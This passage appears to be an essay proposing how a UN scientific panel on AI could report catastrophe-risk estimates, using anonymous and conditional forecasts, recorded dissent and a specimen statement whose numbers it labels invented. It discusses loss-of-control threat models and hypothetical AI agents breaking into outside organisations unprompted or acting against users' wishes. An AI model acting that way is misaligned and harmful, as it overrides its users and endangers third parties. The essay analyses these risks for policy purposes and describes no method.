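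A panel could also publish every estimate without names. Readers would see whether the estimates were evenly spread or fell into separate groups, and employers would find it harder to punish a member for an inconvenient answer. On a panel of 40 named people, however, colleagues may still guess who gave the most extreme figure, and a court with jurisdiction might order the secretariat to hand over the names. Readers also cannot judge a forecaster's record unless they can link her answers from year to year. Giving each member a permanent code number would let them do so, but it would also make it easier to guess who each member is.

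Conditional probabilities can show what panel members disagree about. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require AI with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will have the capabilities within five years. If it does, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will also have the tendency, and if it has both, a 25% chance that people will deploy it where it can do irreversible damage. Her estimate is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2%. A colleague who arrives at 0.1% may differ from her only about the tendency. The panel would then know which research might narrow the gap between their estimates.

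Forecasters answered a question of this kind in the pilot study on the speed of AI progress. The estimated probability of a sudden acceleration rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. That was presumably the superforecasters' estimate, because the AI experts' was already 20%. A government could watch for that milestone, knowing in advance that reaching it would make the forecasters much more worried.

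A conditional estimate also suits a panel that, like the UN's, has to inform policy without prescribing it. The members can say how likely a catastrophe is if companies keep their present safeguards and how likely it is if they adopt stricter ones, and leave the choice to governments. It offers some legal protection too, because nobody can fault an estimate for what happened if its condition was never met. But if the condition is vague, a forecaster can always excuse a bad estimate by claiming afterwards that the condition was not met.

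Finally, the panel could record dissent. The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and its disclaimer says that members need not endorse every point, but readers cannot tell from this who disagreed with what. A short minority statement would preserve estimates that might otherwise be dropped to reach agreed wording. After a catastrophe, a dissenter who had warned of a higher risk would be legally safer, but a lawyer could use the dissent to argue that the majority had been warned.

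None of these designs requires immunity, and a panel could combine all of them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. An estimate in that report might read as follows, with all numbers invented:

> The numbers in this specimen are invented. We asked all 40 members how likely it is that, between 1 June 2027 and 31 May 2032, AI will cause at least one million deaths within a twelve-month period. We count deaths that would not have happened without AI, whether people misused it or it acted against its users' wishes. We exclude military uses, which are outside our mandate. Thirty-four members gave an estimate. The median was 2%, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.5% to 8%, and the full range was 0.01% to 40%. Six members declined because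 they think the evidence cannot support a number. An annex contains their reasons and all 34 estimates, without names. The members think there is a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will complete most month-long research projects without human help. Their median estimate for the catastrophe is 4% if this happens and 0.7% if it does not. They also think there is a 30% chance that, by 31 May 2028, AI agents will break into the systems of at least ten outside organizations in a single incident without being told to. We will report whether this happens and revise all our estimates every year.

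The conditional estimates are roughly consistent with the overall one, since 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 0.7% is about 2%. Group medians need not be this consistent, but a large mismatch would suggest that some members had misunderstood the questions.

The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, so its estimate would leave out some of the ways AI might kill a million people. Readers who took 2% as the total risk would underestimate it, so the panel would have to state next to the number that it excludes military uses.

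The forecast about break-ins is included because it can be checked within a year. A few dozen forecasts like it would show whether the members tend to expect too much trouble or too little. A panel that was badly wrong on most of them would deserve less trust about catastrophe, though a good record would not prove it right, since someone can be good at predicting small incidents and bad at predicting unprecedented ones.

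Dated estimates would also show how much events change the experts' views. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control as they defined it. In September, Bengio said in the UN panel's press release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. Readers can tell that the experts became more worried, but not how much their estimates rose.

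If a catastrophe happened after the panel published the specimen statement, its members would be in a fairly strong position, because they would not have told anyone there was no danger and could show how they reached their figures. Governments might find the statement less comfortable. A quarter of the experts who answered put the chance at 8% or more, and a government that had taken no precautions would have to explain why it thought that risk was acceptable.
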